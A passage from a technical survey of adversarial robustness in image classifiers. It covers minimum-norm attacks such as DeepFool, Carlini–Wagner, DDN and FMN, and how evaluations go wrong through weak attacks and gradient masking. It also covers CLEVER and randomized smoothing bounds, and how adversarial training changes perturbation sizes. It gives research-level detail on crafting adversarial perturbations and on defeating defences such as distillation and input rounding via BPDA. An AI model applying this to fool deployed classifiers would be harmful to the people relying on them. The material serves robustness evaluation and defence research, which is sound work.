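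But a perturbation that meets the boundary at a right angle is not always the shortest. Take the score x₁x₂ − 0.01 and the input (0.5, 0.5). By symmetry, DeepFool moves down the diagonal and meets the boundary at (0.1, 0.1), at a right angle and a distance of 0.57. The points (0.48, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.48) are also on the boundary, but only 0.48 from the input. SuperDeepFool's projection does not change DeepFool's perturbation here, because that perturbation is already perpendicular to the boundary.

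### A penalty for staying in the correct class

Carlini and Wagner turn the search into a single minimisation. In its untargeted form, which accepts any wrong class, the attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\left(f_y(x+\delta)-\max_{j\neq y}f_j(x+\delta),\ 0\right).$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second, weighted by the constant c, is a penalty that falls to zero once a wrong class scores at least as high as the correct class y.

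In the two-value example, the penalty is c times the score wherever the score is positive. With c = 0.5, the minimum is at (0.67, 0.50), where the score is still 0.44, so the attack fails. With c = 1, the minimum is the nearest boundary point, (0.5, 0.25). Any larger c has the same exact minimum, but when c is large, the first steps of gradient descent put too much weight on lowering the score, and the search often ends farther from the input than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that succeeds. To compare losses, they ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps for one input and target class.

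In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found that the best constant for an MNIST picture ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Attacks on adversarially trained models often needed larger constants than attacks on standard models, so a search tuned on a standard model may be weaker against an adversarially trained one.

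The choice of loss also affects how small a perturbation the search finds. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the best loss gave perturbations about a third as large as those from the worst, cross-entropy. The gradient of cross-entropy is tiny near the original picture, so c has to be very large for the search to move at all. By the time the search nears the boundary, c is roughly a million times too large. The difference between logits changes much more evenly between the original picture and the boundary.

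Carlini and Wagner keep the perturbed image valid in two ways. They write each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and let the search vary w freely. After the search, they round every value to one of the 256 levels that an image file can store. If rounding undoes a very small perturbation, they repair it by changing one value at a time.

ALMA, a later attack, avoids the separate search for c by updating the perturbation and the penalty weight together in a single run (*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, 2020).

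### Shrinking and growing the radius

It is easier to find the worst perturbation within a fixed radius than to find the smallest one that works, because projection can enforce a radius but cannot enforce a misclassification. Rony and colleagues' attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), therefore works with a radius and changes it as it goes. Each iteration has three parts:

1. Take a step of fixed length in the direction that raises the cross-entropy loss.
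2. If the current picture already fools the model, multiply the radius by 1 − γ. Otherwise multiply it by 1 + γ.
3. Rescale the perturbation to exactly the new radius and reset any pixel value outside the range from 0 to 1.

The attack returns the smallest successful perturbation it found. Suppose that γ is 0.05, the boundary is 0.707 away and the search has already found the right direction. Radii of 0.80, 0.76 and 0.722 succeed, 0.686 fails and 0.720 succeeds. A failure and a success together multiply the radius by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the successful radii shrink towards the boundary by a quarter of a percent at a time. The method is much faster because it needs no penalty constant. Rony and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures in under ten minutes, compared with over 35 hours for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

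DDN works only in ℓ2. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Its attack, FMN, lets the perturbation lie anywhere within the radius, because stretching it to the full length would hinder the search for perturbations that change only a few values. FMN uses the difference between logits in place of cross-entropy. It sets the first radius to the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary, which is 0.56 in the two-value example, and shrinks γ during the run so that the swings across the boundary get smaller.

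FMN can also start from an image of another class. A ten-step binary search along the line between that image and the original finds a point close to the decision boundary, and the attack continues from there.

The newest attack of this kind is APGDmin, which Scionis and colleagues introduced in 2026. It adapts APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size and forms part of AutoAttack. APGD searches within a fixed perturbation budget, so an evaluator has to run it repeatedly with different budgets to find the smallest perturbation. APGDmin needs only one run. It takes its first radius from the first-order estimate. When it finds an adversarial example, it shrinks the radius towards the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation found so far, and when it doesn't, it expands the radius. The step size changes in proportion to the radius. At set checkpoints, the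 attack may also halve its step size and return to the best adversarial example found so far.

### Several searches for each picture

All these searches follow gradients, so they can stop at a boundary point that is closer to the original picture than its neighbours but farther than another part of the boundary. Random restarts reduce this risk. In the example with the score x₁x₂ − 0.01, a search with an adjustable radius can move towards one of the two nearer points if it starts slightly off the diagonal. Carlini and Wagner draw new starting points from a ball around the original picture, with a radius equal to the smallest distance found so far.

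Targeted runs also reduce the risk. An untargeted run tends to follow whichever class looks nearest at the start, but another class's boundary may be closer. Each targeted run pushes the picture towards one chosen wrong class, and the evaluator keeps the result closest to the original. Scionis and colleagues target the nine wrong classes with the highest scores and count any misclassification as a success, even into a class other than the target.

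Each successful attack gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest perturbation, so an evaluator can combine attacks by keeping the smallest distance any of them finds for each picture. The table gives made-up distances for three attacks.

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Attack B | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Attack C | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
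| Smallest | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Attack B has the lowest mean of the three, but the combination's mean is a quarter lower still. The same rule applies within a single run. Many implementations return the last picture of the search, which may not be the best, so Cinà and colleagues record the best picture found during the run.

The AttackBench benchmark compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Each attack could use at most 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. The benchmark scores an attack from 0 to 100 by how close its perturbations come in size to the smallest that any attack found. No attack reached 100 in any norm. For ℓ2 perturbations on CIFAR-10, DDN and APGD both scored 92.9, while two implementations of DeepFool scored 40.6 and 32.3, among the five lowest results.

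Implementations of the same attack can score very differently, so a report that names only the attack leaves out much of what determines the result. In ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored about 91 and the version in the ART library about 26. ART's default was five random starts instead of one, which used up the queries before the attack had tried smaller perturbation budgets. Restarts therefore help only if the query limit is high enough to allow them. In ℓ2 on ImageNet, the AdvLib library's APGD, which used a loss based on logits, scored 95.9, and the original code, which used cross-entropy, scored 36.2. Cinà and colleagues also found coding errors, including implementations that crashed partway through.

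Scionis and colleagues used a computer search on 17 models to choose combinations of attacks, restarts and targeted runs, then tested the combinations on 13 other models. At the usual ℓ2 budget for ImageNet, one of the test models had 20.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination with 12,000 queries. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 percentage points on average. AutoAttack, the standard evaluation, can therefore overestimate robust accuracy by several percentage points, mostly in norms that have received less attention.

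More queries can only lower the estimated distances, so Scionis and colleagues save effort by rejecting a new model if it already looks worse after 4,000 queries than an established model does after 12,000. This rule is sensible but doesn't prove that the new model is less robust, because the established model's distances are also upper limits that a stronger attack might lower.

### How weak attacks inflate the number

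Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues developed DeepFool in response to weak attacks. In their tests on several networks, the fast gradient sign method needed perturbations about five times as large as DeepFool's. When they trained a CIFAR-10 network further on examples from the fast gradient sign method, measuring robustness with the same method exaggerated the benefit and missed a loss of robustness after the first epoch that DeepFool detected.

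Later attacks have overtaken DeepFool in the same way. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran seven attacks on one robust MNIST network, with these results:

| Attack | Inputs fooled | Median ℓ2 distance | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 93.4% | 5.31 | 43 |
| FAB | 99.98% | 3.34 | 10,000 |
| DDN | 99.27% | 1.46 | 1,000 |
| SuperDeepFool | 100% | 1.37 | 52 |
| FMN | 89.08% | 1.34 | 1,000 |
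| ALMA | 100% | 1.26 | 1,000 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.63% | none | 90,000 |

FAB is an attack that moves along the decision boundary towards the original picture. ALMA fooled the network on every input, so the true median cannot exceed 1.26. An evaluator who used only DeepFool would have reported a distance more than four times as large. The Carlini–Wagner attack used by far the most computation and failed on over 95% of the inputs. On a standard CIFAR-10 network in the same paper, it succeeded on every input and had a median close to the best. Good results on standard models are therefore weak evidence that an attack will work well on a robust one.

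The number of iterations matters as much as the choice of attack. Cutting the iterations from 1,000 to 100 raised ALMA's median perturbation size on the MNIST network fourfold and lowered FMN's success rate from 89% to 68%.

Weak attacks inflate some models' distances by a larger factor than others', which distorts comparisons between models. In the same paper's ImageNet tests, the median distance for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was 4.4 times that of a standard one when measured with DeepFool, and about nine times when measured with SuperDeepFool. DeepFool, the weaker attack, inflated the standard model's distance more, so it understated the gain from adversarial training.

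### Counting failed attacks

A minimum-norm attack does not limit the size of the perturbation, so in principle it should always succeed. It could change the original into any picture that the model places in another class, though this would usually take a large perturbation. Cinà and colleagues therefore treat any failure as a sign that something is wrong with the attack or its settings.

Attacks still fail on some pictures, and how an evaluator counts these failures can change the result considerably. Suppose an attack finds distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on four pictures and fails on a fifth.

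- If the evaluator leaves out the failure, the mean and the median are both 0.5.
- If the failure counts as an infinite distance, the median is 0.6 and there is no finite mean.
- If the evaluator uses the distance to a picture of another class, say 3.0, the median is still 0.6 but the mean is 1.0.

Leaving failures out of the average favors attacks that succeed only on easy pictures. In one of Carlini and Wagner's comparisons, which used the hardest target class for each MNIST digit, an attack with a loss based on softmax probabilities had a mean distance of 2.93, and one with the same loss based on logits had a mean of 6.03. The first mean is less than half the second, but it covers only the 18% of digits on which the first attack succeeded, while the second attack succeeded on all of them.

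The median with failures counted as infinite is the safest of these summaries, because it is still an upper bound on the true median. It is finite only when the attack's success rate is above 50%, and that rate should be reported with it. Failed attacks are harder to detect from robust accuracy, which counts an input as robust whenever the attack fails.

### Gradient masking

Attacks fail on some models even though the decision boundary has not moved. One cause is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples, although small successful perturbations still exist.

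Defensive distillation is the classic case. It trains one network on the ordinary labels and a second on the first network's softened probabilities, dividing the logits by a constant both times. Removing the division after training saturates the softmax function, which causes the same vanishing gradients as in the overconfident CIFAR-10 model described earlier. The success rate of the attacks then in use fell from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which work on the logits directly, succeeded on 100% of the pictures. Adversarial examples from an unprotected network also fooled the distilled one. This is a useful warning sign, because an attack that never used the distilled network's gradients should not succeed where attacks on those gradients fail.

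Other defences mask gradients by rounding pixel values or compressing the picture before it reaches the network, or by adding small bumps to the loss around each training picture. Attackers usually get around rounding and compression with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the defence normally in the forward pass but treats it as if it changed nothing when computing gradients. This works because the rounded or compressed picture is nearly identical to the original. Starting the attack from a random point often helps against bumps in the loss.

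*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that gradient masking is a matter of degree and proposes several measures of it. Without such measures, an evaluator who suspects masking has to design a stronger attack by hand, which is slow and often far from obvious. Scionis and colleagues use only attacks that follow gradients in their combinations, and they acknowledge that their results are not reliable for defences that hide gradients.

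### Estimated and proven lower limits

Because attacks can fail for so many reasons, researchers have looked for a measure that does not depend on any attack. CLEVER, a score that Weng, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, estimates a lower limit on the minimal perturbation size. It starts from Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee, with L for the steepest gradient of the score gap within a radius R:

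$$\text{lower limit}=\min\left(\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{L},\ R\right).$$

CLEVER estimates L instead of bounding it. It measures the size of the gradient at many random points within the radius, takes the largest value from each batch of points, and fits an extreme value distribution to these values to estimate the overall maximum.

The result is a guarantee only if L is at least as large as the true maximum. In the two-value example, the steepest gradient for valid inputs is √5, which gives the correct lower limit of 0.56. If the maximum estimated from samples were only 1.5, the score would be 1.25/1.5 = 0.83, which exceeds the true distance of 0.707.

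Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed how to produce this error deliberately. A staircase function placed in front of a fragile network rounds every pixel value to one of 255 levels. The predictions barely change, but the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so the sampled gradients are all zero and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with very steep ramps, which the theory allows, and noted that random samples are less likely to land on narrower ramps.

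Numerical rounding can have the same effect without any deliberate defence, and this can't be detected from the CLEVER score. Goodfellow concluded that CLEVER only estimates a bound, so the score itself is not guaranteed to be one.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is a tool for designers with full access to their network, who know about the staircase and can use BPDA to compute gradients as if it were absent. CLEVER also uses logits, which avoids a saturated softmax, and samples many random points, which should get around small bumps in the loss.

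They tested the reply on an ImageNet network, using 100 pictures and the second-most-likely class as the target. The average score was 0.142 without a defence, 0.102 with coarser rounding of the colours and 0.115 with JPEG compression. As hoped, neither defence raised the score. Without a defence, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average distance of 0.206 on the same pictures, so the score was also below the upper limit given by the attack.

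The reply deals with masking that the evaluator knows about and can bypass. It does not answer the objections that masking may go unnoticed and that a finite sample can miss the steepest gradient. A score below the distance an attack found may be a true lower limit, but the comparison does not prove that it is.

Randomized smoothing gives a proven lower bound on the smallest perturbation, but only for a modified classifier and with high probability. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the picture many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common prediction. A small perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change each class's share of the votes only by a limited amount. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning class has a probability of at least p > ½ under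 the noise, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the prediction, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This length is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5, it is 0.42 for p = 0.8 and 1.16 for p = 0.99. The evaluator has to estimate p by sampling and uses a lower confidence bound, which limits the radius. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the certified radius at 99.9% confidence is about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. The proof uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot inflate the result. However, certifying each picture takes thousands of network runs, and more noise usually lowers accuracy on clean pictures.

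## Measured perturbation sizes in standard and adversarially trained models

Adversarial training raised the average perturbation size about fourfold on a tiny network where a verifier could compute sizes exactly, and the estimated median size about ninefold on a large ImageNet network. Both figures depend on how the researchers set up the comparison, and the gain is much smaller for some images, directions and norms.

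### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Comparing two models isolates the effect of adversarial training only if the models differ in no other way. Architecture alone can change the distances noticeably. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on unmodified images, with and without pooling layers, which merge neighbouring values into one. The median ℓ2 distance under SuperDeepFool was 0.21 with max-pooling and 0.16 without it, a difference of about 30%. Under the weaker DeepFool attack, the medians were 0.90 and 0.40, which exaggerated the difference to more than a factor of two.

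The comparison also has to use the same test pictures, the same norm, and the same treatment of pictures that a model already misclassifies. That treatment affects the two models differently because adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Suppose a standard model classifies 95% of the pictures correctly, with an average distance of 0.10 on those pictures, and an adversarially trained model classifies 80% correctly, with an average of 1.00.

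- If misclassified pictures count as zero, the averages are 0.095 and 0.80, a ratio of 8.4.
- If the evaluator leaves them out, the ratio is 10, but the two averages cover different pictures. The adversarially trained model is excused from the ones it found hardest.
- If the evaluator measures the distance to any change of label, a misclassified picture gets a positive distance, and a model gains credit for errors that are hard to undo.

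Comparing only pictures that both models classify correctly avoids most of these problems, but it leaves out the other pictures. Published studies treat misclassified pictures differently. The DeepFool and SuperDeepFool papers measure the distance to any change of label, while Scionis and colleagues count misclassified pictures as zero. Distances from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even for the same dataset and norm.

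### The first measurements

In the 2015 DeepFool paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published an early comparison of perturbation sizes before and after adversarial training. They divided the ℓ2 length of each perturbation by that of the image and averaged the result over the test set. Before adversarial training, the average was 0.20 and 0.11 for two MNIST networks, and 0.030 and 0.023 for two CIFAR-10 networks. For two ImageNet networks it was below 0.003, so a perturbation several hundred times smaller than the image was enough to change the classification.

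They then trained the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs on only DeepFool's perturbed pictures, at half the learning rate. As a control, they ran five extra epochs on the original pictures. Training on the perturbed pictures raised the average distance by about 50% on MNIST and by about 40% for Network in Network, one of the CIFAR-10 networks. The four networks' test error on unperturbed pictures fell slightly, for example from 22.6% to 20.0% for the weaker CIFAR-10 network.

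Training on examples from the fast gradient sign method, whose perturbations were several times larger than DeepFool's, reduced the distance for some networks instead of increasing it, and raised the test error of all four. For Network in Network, the error rose from 11.5% to 21.2%. To check whether size was the cause, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by two and by three before training on them. The resulting distances were smaller than with the original perturbations.

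Their explanation is that an oversized perturbation can change what the picture shows. For example, a handwritten "1" may come to look like a "7" while its training label is still "1". The later theory of Ding and colleagues suggests another, compatible cause, which is that a training step with a budget above the current distance to the boundary can move the boundary in either direction.

These gains are small by later standards. DeepFool produced both the training examples and the measurements, so a network might have become harder only for DeepFool to attack. Checking this requires a method guaranteed to find an adversarial perturbation if one exists.

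### Exact distances on a tiny network

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used a program called Reluplex instead of an attack. Given a network, a picture and a distance, Reluplex either finds an adversarial example within that distance or proves that none exists. It can fail only by running out of time, whereas an attack can miss an adversarial example without any sign that it has.

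A binary search turns these yes-or-no answers into a distance. For each picture and each wrong class, the Carlini–Wagner attack first finds an adversarial example, say at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.042. The smallest perturbation then lies between 0 and 0.042, and Reluplex checks whether an adversarial example exists within the midpoint distance, 0.021. If it finds one, the upper end of the range drops to that example's distance. If it proves there is none, the lower end rises to 0.021. The search stops when the range is narrower than 0.001, which takes about six checks in this case.

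Carlini and colleagues had to use a very small network because the computation grows so quickly with network size. The network had three layers, fewer than 100 hidden neurons and about 20,000 weights, and it reached 97% accuracy on MNIST. They trained one copy normally and one with the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. They then tried to turn each of ten pictures into each of the nine other digits, which gave 90 cases per network. In ℓ∞, Reluplex finished 38 cases on the standard network and 81 on the adversarially trained one, including 35 that it finished on both.

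| Mean ℓ∞ distance | Standard | Adversarially trained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 common cases, exact | 0.039 | 0.165 | 4.2 |
| 35 common cases, Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.042 | 0.180 | 4.3 |
| All 90 cases, smallest distance found | 0.061 | 0.203 | 3.3 |

The paper reports a 423% improvement on the 35 common cases, but 423% is the ratio of the two means, so the increase is 323%.

On the common cases, the exact distance was on average 12.3% smaller than the attack's on the standard network and 11.2% smaller on the adversarially trained one. If adversarial training had merely made gradients misleading, the attack should have done much worse on the adversarially trained network. It did not, so adversarial training moved the boundary for these networks and pictures.

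The factor of 4.2 probably overstates the effect of adversarial training somewhat, because the 35 cases are not a random sample. On the standard network, Reluplex tended to finish the cases with small distances. The distances in the 38 cases it finished average 0.038, which implies an average of about 0.078 for the best distances found in the other 52. The ratio over all 90 cases is 3.3, but this figure is also uncertain because the distances in unfinished cases are only upper limits.

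In seven of the 35 cases, adversarial training reduced the distance, by 12.8% on average. Each case concerns only one target class, so the minimal perturbation size may not have fallen for any picture. For example, a "3" could become easier to turn into an "8" while its nearest boundary, perhaps with "5", moved away. Still, adversarial training can reduce some distances even when it greatly increases the average, and Carlini and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test many inputs.

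The exact distances also showed that in many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the distance the attack found. For the digit "9" on the adversarially trained network, it was 21% to 47% smaller, depending on the target. The gradient had initially led the search away from the nearest adversarial example. Starting with a small step towards the known minimum helped, but an attacker would not know where that minimum is, and random starting steps did not help much.

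Carlini and colleagues could not explain why Reluplex finished so many more cases on the adversarially trained network, since its larger distances should need more checks. They suspected that this network behaved more like a linear function, so they counted how many neurons switched on or off between each picture and its adversarial example. The counts did not differ significantly between the two networks.

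### Distances over the course of training

Measuring only at the end of training cannot show whether adversarial training pushes the decision boundary away from the data or stops it from moving closer. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, tested this by running DeepFool after every epoch on 1,000 training pictures and 1,000 test pictures. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. When DeepFool failed on a picture, they added random noise and tried again until it succeeded, so the averages included every picture.

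Under standard training, the average distance started very low, jumped during the first epoch, and then declined. The decline was steepest in the early epochs but continued late in training, when the error rates had almost stopped changing. Training and test pictures had nearly the same distances throughout.

For adversarial training, Mickisch and colleagues replaced half of each batch with PGD examples and kept the architecture and loss function the same. The distance again jumped in the first epoch but then stayed high, falling slightly on Fashion-MNIST and rising slightly on MNIST. By the end, the average ℓ2 distance on MNIST was nearly twice the standard network's.

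In these experiments, much of the difference came from adversarial training preventing a decline in the distances. Mickisch and colleagues considered two explanations for the decline and found evidence against both. Overfitting is a poor explanation because the distances fell while the test error was still improving. Lack of capacity is also a poor one because the same architecture kept larger distances under adversarial training. This second argument is weaker than it looks, since a small network might achieve large distances only by giving up some accuracy.

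They suggest that misclassified pictures are part of the cause. Under both kinds of training, these pictures lay much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. Cross-entropy penalises the errors, so training moves the boundary towards the misclassified pictures. Once the boundary has passed a picture, that picture is classified correctly but still lies very close to the boundary. However, the correctly classified pictures as a group moved closer by more than these newly corrected pictures could account for.

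The study's use of DeepFool is a weakness because the attack's error can change as the network changes, and this could cause some of the trend. Mickisch and colleagues recommend repeating the measurements with stronger attacks or formal verification.

### Distances in larger networks

The ImageNet comparison by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, mentioned earlier, tested seven attacks on a standard ResNet-50 and on one adversarially trained in ℓ2. The table gives the median ℓ2 distance for each attack on each model.

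| Attack | Standard | Adversarially trained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.31 | 1.36 | 4.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.21 | 1.17 | 5.6 |
| DDN | 0.17 | 1.10 | 6.5 |
| FAB | 0.10 | 0.81 | 8.1 |
| FMN | 0.10 | 0.82 | 8.2 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 0.80 | 8.9 |

The four attacks that found the smallest perturbations give ratios between 8 and 9. A median rounded to 0.09 could be anything from 0.085 to 0.095, so SuperDeepFool's ratio is between 8.4 and 9.5.

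Even after a ninefold increase, the distance is small. A 224×224 colour picture has 150,528 values. A perturbation of length 0.80, spread evenly over these values, changes each by about half of one of the 255 brightness steps, compared with about a seventeenth of a step for a length of 0.09. The usual ℓ2 budget for ImageNet is 3.0, nearly four times the adversarially trained model's median, so perturbations within that budget can make the model misclassify well over half of the pictures.

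Gains on CIFAR-10 are similar. For a WideResNet-28-10, the median ℓ2 distance was 0.09 after standard training. A model that Rony and colleagues had trained on DDN's perturbations had a median of 0.71 under the strongest attack. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained their own model for 200 epochs on unmodified images, then for 60 on SuperDeepFool's perturbations, which were limited to a length of 2.6. Its median was 1.01, about eleven times the standard model's.

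This follows the original DeepFool experiment, but with a stronger attack and much longer training. SuperDeepFool also gave the lowest distance for the model trained on it, so that model had not simply learned to resist its own training attack. The model's clean accuracy was 90.8%, slightly above the DDN-trained model's 89.0%. At the usual budget of 0.5, however, the two adversarially trained models had nearly the same robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 68.1% and 67.5%. The gap in their medians comes mainly from images that need perturbations well above 0.5 to be misclassified.

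### How the gain depends on the training budget

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at every whole-number ℓ∞ budget from 1/255 to 12/255, then attacked each model with 20-step PGD at several budgets. The accuracies they report allow a rough estimate of the median minimal perturbation size, which is the budget at which robust accuracy falls to 50%, with misclassified pictures counted as zero. The last column of the table gives this estimate, obtained by linear interpolation between the nearest tested budgets. All budgets are in units of 1/255.

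| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2 | At 4 | At 8 | At 12 | Estimated median distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 85.6% | 18.2% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | about 1 |
| 1 | 88.3% | 71.8% | 41.5% | 7.7% | 0.9% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 88.8% | 77.9% | 56.4% | 19.4% | 4.3% | 4.6 |
| 4 | 88.1% | 79.1% | 65.5% | 36.2% | 15.5% | 6.0 |
| 8 | 84.6% | 76.7% | 68.5% | 48.8% | 31.2% | 7.7 |
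| 12 | 83.5% | 71.0% | 65.2% | 52.5% | 39.3% | 8.7 |

The gains from a larger training budget shrink quickly. A budget of one step roughly triples the median perturbation size, while going from 8 to 12 adds only one step to it. At small budgets the median ends up well above the budget, although the training objective doesn't require this. At a budget of 8 the median about equals the budget, and at 12 it is below the budget, so most test pictures still fail within the budget used in training.

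Adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy, but here a small budget appears to raise it relative to the standard model. This comparison is not fair, because Sridhar and colleagues trained the standard model for 50 epochs and the others for 200, with a different batch size. The models with budgets from 1 to 12 share one training recipe, apart from a PGD step size that grows with the budget, so comparing them better shows the effect of the budget.

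A larger training budget increases the median distance to the boundary, but not the distance for every picture. At a test budget of 2, the model trained with a budget of 4 does best, and the model trained with a budget of 12 does 8 points worse. The latter does worse on pictures near the boundary, some of which it now misclassifies without any attack, while pictures that were already easier end up farther from the boundary. Ding and colleagues had observed the same unevenness in the distances of individual training pictures.

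Sridhar and colleagues recommend choosing a training budget somewhat above the attack strength the model must withstand. Their ResNet-18 did best with a training budget of 4 against attacks of strength 2, and 8 against attacks of strength 4. Against attacks of strength 8, a WideResNet-28-10 did best with a training budget of 10, reaching 55.8% accuracy compared with 53.7% at a budget of 8. The advice is reasonable, but accuracy at neighbouring budgets often differs by less than a point, so the best budget may vary from one training run to the next.

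### Which directions gain the most

The minimal perturbation size is the distance in the most vulnerable direction. Evaluators can also measure how far the boundary lies in other directions, by letting the perturbation vary only within a chosen set S:

$$r_S(x)=\min_{\delta\in S}\ \|\delta\|_2\quad\text{subject to a change of label at }x+\delta.$$

A restriction can only increase the distance. In the linear example f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 at (0.5, 0.5), the unrestricted ℓ2 distance is 0.3. It is 0.375 if only x₂ may change and 0.5 if only x₁ may change.

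Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, applied this idea to image frequencies. The discrete cosine transform writes a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies describe fine texture. The researchers divided the frequencies into small blocks and used a restricted version of DeepFool to find the distance to the boundary within each block.

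In standard networks for MNIST and ImageNet, the distance to the decision boundary was small at low frequencies and large at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the distances were much more even. After adversarial training with ℓ2 PGD, distances increased across the spectrum on all three datasets, and the increase was largest at high frequencies. On ImageNet, the distance at high frequencies had already been well beyond the size of the perturbations used in training.

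The perturbations do not directly explain this pattern. During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, nearly all of their energy was in the low frequencies, yet the boundary moved most in the high ones. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that a network has a nearby boundary only in directions where it has learned features that help separate the classes. Adversarial training disrupts some of those features, so the network stops using them and the boundary moves far away in those directions.

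Several experiments support the link between features and distance:

- They trained a network on artificial data with 100 dimensions, only one of which carried the label. The median distance was 2.5 along that dimension and 102 within three random directions at right angles to it.
- They swapped the low and high frequencies of every training picture. On MNIST and ImageNet the pattern of distances roughly swapped as well, so it comes from the data and not just from the architecture.
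- They removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training pictures. The network's high-frequency distances became very large, while its accuracy on the original test pictures fell by only about 3 percentage points.

The filtered CIFAR-10 data show that a network can become insensitive to a range of perturbations without training on adversarial examples. The standard CIFAR-10 network relied heavily on the frequencies that the filter removes, and its accuracy on filtered pictures was only 27%.

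These results fit the statistical model of Tsipras and colleagues, in which adversarial training removes the weak features. Averaging over directions can be misleading, because a tenfold gain at high frequencies does not increase the minimal perturbation size if the nearest boundary lies at low frequencies. An attacker who knows this can search only low frequencies and lose little.

The gain in perturbation size can also be specific to a few pictures. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a trained CIFAR-10 network, replaced 100 of its training pictures with their DeepFool versions, and trained it a little further, which left test accuracy at 90%. The decision boundary moved far away from those 100 pictures in the direction of the original perturbation, but changed much less around 1,000 unmodified pictures.

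### Whether the gain carries over to other norms

Robustness in one norm guarantees some robustness in every other norm, but usually very little. No single value can change by more than the ℓ2 length of the whole perturbation, so a CIFAR-10 model that withstands every ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 also withstands every ℓ2 perturbation of length up to 8/255, or 0.031. The usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5, about sixteen times as large. Conversely, robustness to an ℓ2 length of 0.5 guarantees ℓ∞ robustness only up to 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255. Robustness beyond these guaranteed limits has to be measured experimentally.

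Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack in three norms on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The models they tested included two from Engstrom and colleagues, one trained in ℓ∞ and one in ℓ2, and a similar pair of ResNet-18 models from Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli. They also tested a model trained only in ℓ1 and one trained in three norms at once. The table gives these models' robust accuracies at the usual budgets.

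| Model | ℓ1, budget 12 | ℓ2, budget 0.5 | ℓ∞, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom, trained in ℓ∞ | 4.7% | 59.3% | 51.0% |
| Engstrom, trained in ℓ2 | 26.2% | 70.3% | 29.6% |
| Rade, trained in ℓ∞ | 5.3% | 65.7% | 57.6% |
| Rade, trained in ℓ2 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| Trained in ℓ1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| Trained in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |

Adversarial training in ℓ∞ also gives substantial robustness to ℓ2 attacks. The Engstrom model trained in ℓ∞ keeps 59.3% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, only 11 points less than the one trained in ℓ2. A standard model that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested at the same ℓ2 budget had 0% accuracy. Mickisch and colleagues likewise found that ℓ∞ training raised the average ℓ2 distance.

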